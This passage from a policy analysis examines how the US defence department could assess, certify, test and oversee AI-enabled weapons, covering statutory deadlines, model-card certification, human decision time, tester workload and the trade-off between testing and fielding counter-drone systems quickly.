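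Under the instruction's contract terms, AI services that developers use for proprietary software must guarantee that they won't use government data to train outside models, and must let officials audit their use, MeriTalk reports. These terms protect the government's data, but they are similarly limited because they don't show testers what a supplier has put into a weapon. More broadly, Harper reports that for every AI-enabled capability, the department's components must identify the risks of each use, check performance before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards.

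### The assessment framework that Congress ordered

The fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to form a team from several offices and develop a standard way to assess its AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and ethical principles, with the level of assessment depending on the risk of the model's use. The deadlines are:

| Date | What the law requires |
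|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | The department has named leads for specialist areas |
| 1 June 2027 | The framework is complete |
| 1 January 2028 | The department has assessed its major AI systems |

In early December 2026, the framework was still six months from its deadline. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, give the deadline for forming the team but don't say whether the department met it. They worry that the schedule is slow compared with AI development, and that Congress left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The law requires briefings to Congress as the team reaches its main deadlines, so legislators can ask about progress.

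The definition of a "major" system could also miss dangerous tools, because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those used only for research or testing. Maven would easily qualify, as would a program that helps 500 clerks book travel, but a targeting tool for 40 specialists would not, even if its errors could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that it is unclear how far the framework will apply to smaller systems. A threshold based on the five characteristics and the possible harm would identify dangerous tools with few users better than a user count does.

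A separate section of the act requires a security framework for AI that covers threats such as poisoned data, and requires the department to apply it to contractors. The department must weigh the added security against how much it would slow AI development.

### Certification before contract award

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and require certification before the department awards a contract. Suppliers would have to show that their AI meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Each certified system would come with a model card, a standard document describing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the model has worked, the conditions in which it is expected to do worse, and its known failures. The card would also list uses for which the system is not certified.

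Commercial developers publish such cards voluntarily, but this one would be a required delivery. A planner could use it to answer many of the questions in the classification before the government lost its bargaining power.

The timing is a problem for systems that don't exist yet. A supplier can test a finished recogniser before signing a contract, but it can't test one that it will develop under the contract for a camera another company is still designing. Congress could split the requirement so that suppliers disclose their data and methods before the award and prove performance before fielding.

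Certification could also favour large companies, which can more easily pay for 1,750 trials without knowing whether they will win the contract. The government could reduce this advantage by lending small suppliers test data and range time. A card also describes only one version of a model, so a supplier that retrains its model every week would have to update the card every week.

The explainability standard would need careful wording, because a strict one could exclude most neural networks that recognise images, while a loose one might accept an uninformative heat map as an explanation. Secrecy is also a concern, since a list of conditions in which a weapon fails would be as useful to an enemy as to its operators. Restricting access to the list would protect it but might keep it from some of the troops who need it.

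After the dispute with Anthropic, officials may also worry that suppliers would use the list of uncertified uses to control military decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that certification would not let technology companies dictate policy, and would only give program managers, operators and Congress a common understanding of what a system can do. That answer is more convincing if government testers write the list from their results and commanders can seek an exception than if the supplier writes the list and the contract makes it binding.

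The group pairs certification with a rule that a human must have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon can attack, with waivers and an exemption for defences that can't wait. It cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, suggesting that people gain little awareness of a situation in less than about three seconds and keep improving until about seven. The group also argues that operators with ten seconds or less can't properly assess and override a recommendation, which makes five seconds look too short to ensure real oversight. Measuring how many errors operators catch with a particular weapon would be a better basis for the minimum.

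### Who would check all this

A classification that adds duties also requires more testers. After the 2025 staff cuts, the Pentagon's operational test office had nearly four programs to oversee for each civilian post, up from about two. Programs vary in size, so the ratio is only a rough measure of workload, but it suggests that the office can't take on detailed assurance cases for every system with AI.

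Programs could share some of the work. Kapusta and colleagues suggest a database of hazards common in AI-enabled systems, and argue that clear, consistent requirements would speed up fielding. The services could also pool locked test sets, so that each drone program wouldn't have to collect its own images of the same tanks in snow. Sharing would save less work on joint tests and on supervising operators, which depend more on how a particular unit uses its equipment.

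The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could add to the demand. Hegseth announced it on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, but Congress has to authorise such a command. Vincent reports that its planners must issue instructions on robotics careers by 4 December and discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of the year. The planners say Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law.

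New robotics careers could help with sustainment if they include jobs monitoring and retraining models. If current dates hold, however, the command could be rapidly buying drones before the department finishes assessing its major AI systems. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027, four months after the deadline for the assessment framework and three months before the deadline for the assessments.

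### When delay is the greater risk

Testing takes time, and troops can die while they wait for a weapon that would have protected them. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is too sweeping as a general rule, but it can be right for a particular system.

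Counter-drone weapons are a strong example because unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over US bases. Hegseth's September memo limits repeat safety reviews of these weapons and requires officials to treat delay in approving them as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version from November requires them to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

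The memo's main provisions appear in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The memo leaves testing in place but requires officials to reuse relevant test results and earlier approvals. They must also grant interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The rules on when troops may use the weapons stay the same.

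Waiting for more tests is worthwhile if they would prevent more harm, on average, than the delay would allow. Suppose a base suffers one damaging drone attack every ten months, and a new weapon would stop half of them. Waiting three months would allow an average of 0.15 attacks (3 × 0.1 × 0.5) that the weapon could have stopped. Suppose the tests also have a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause one equally harmful accident during the weapon's five years of service. They would prevent an average of 0.2 accidents, so waiting would be slightly better. If the base suffered an attack every month, waiting would allow 1.5 attacks, and fielding the weapon immediately would be much better.

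Often a better choice than either is for the base to use the weapon while the three months of testing continue. If the accident is equally likely at any time in the weapon's five years, the flaw adds only about 0.01 expected accidents before testers find it. The base gets almost all the benefit of both the weapon and the tests. This works only if the tests finish and the possible accident is no worse than the attacks. A small risk of shooting down an airliner could easily outweigh the damage from several drone attacks.

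ExecutiveGov reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. An official with weak evidence may therefore find it easier to approve the weapon than to justify a delay. If approvals required an equally specific explanation, including which claims still lack evidence, officials would have a reason to weigh the risks of both approval and delay.

### Which duties could depend on the risk

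Some duties should apply to every learned component because they cost little and are hard to make up for later. These include declaring the component, recording its version and data, and settling who may use its recordings. The amount of testing and the independence of the testers could vary with the harm that an error might cause and the chance that somebody would catch it first. For two earlier examples, a reasonable division might be:

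| Duty | Model that inspects engine parts in a depot | Drone that may choose a target after losing its radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the learned component and record its version | Yes | Yes |
| Failure-free trials | About 300, if a technician checks its work | At least 3,000 in each main operating condition |
| Who reviews the results | The program's own testers | Testers outside the program |
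| Monitoring | A sample every few months | Recordings from every mission where recovery is possible |
| Interim approval | Yes, with the technician's check | Only in a restricted area, with an expiry date |

This would soften the two-characteristic rule from the previous section, because the depot would have only modest duties even if the rule flagged its model.

Program managers would have a motive to understate the risk, so someone outside the program should confirm the level, and interim approvals should end automatically on a fixed date. A program would then have to finish the tests to keep its weapon in service. If the approval continued until somebody objected, noticing the missing evidence would fall to a test office that has lost most of its civilian posts.
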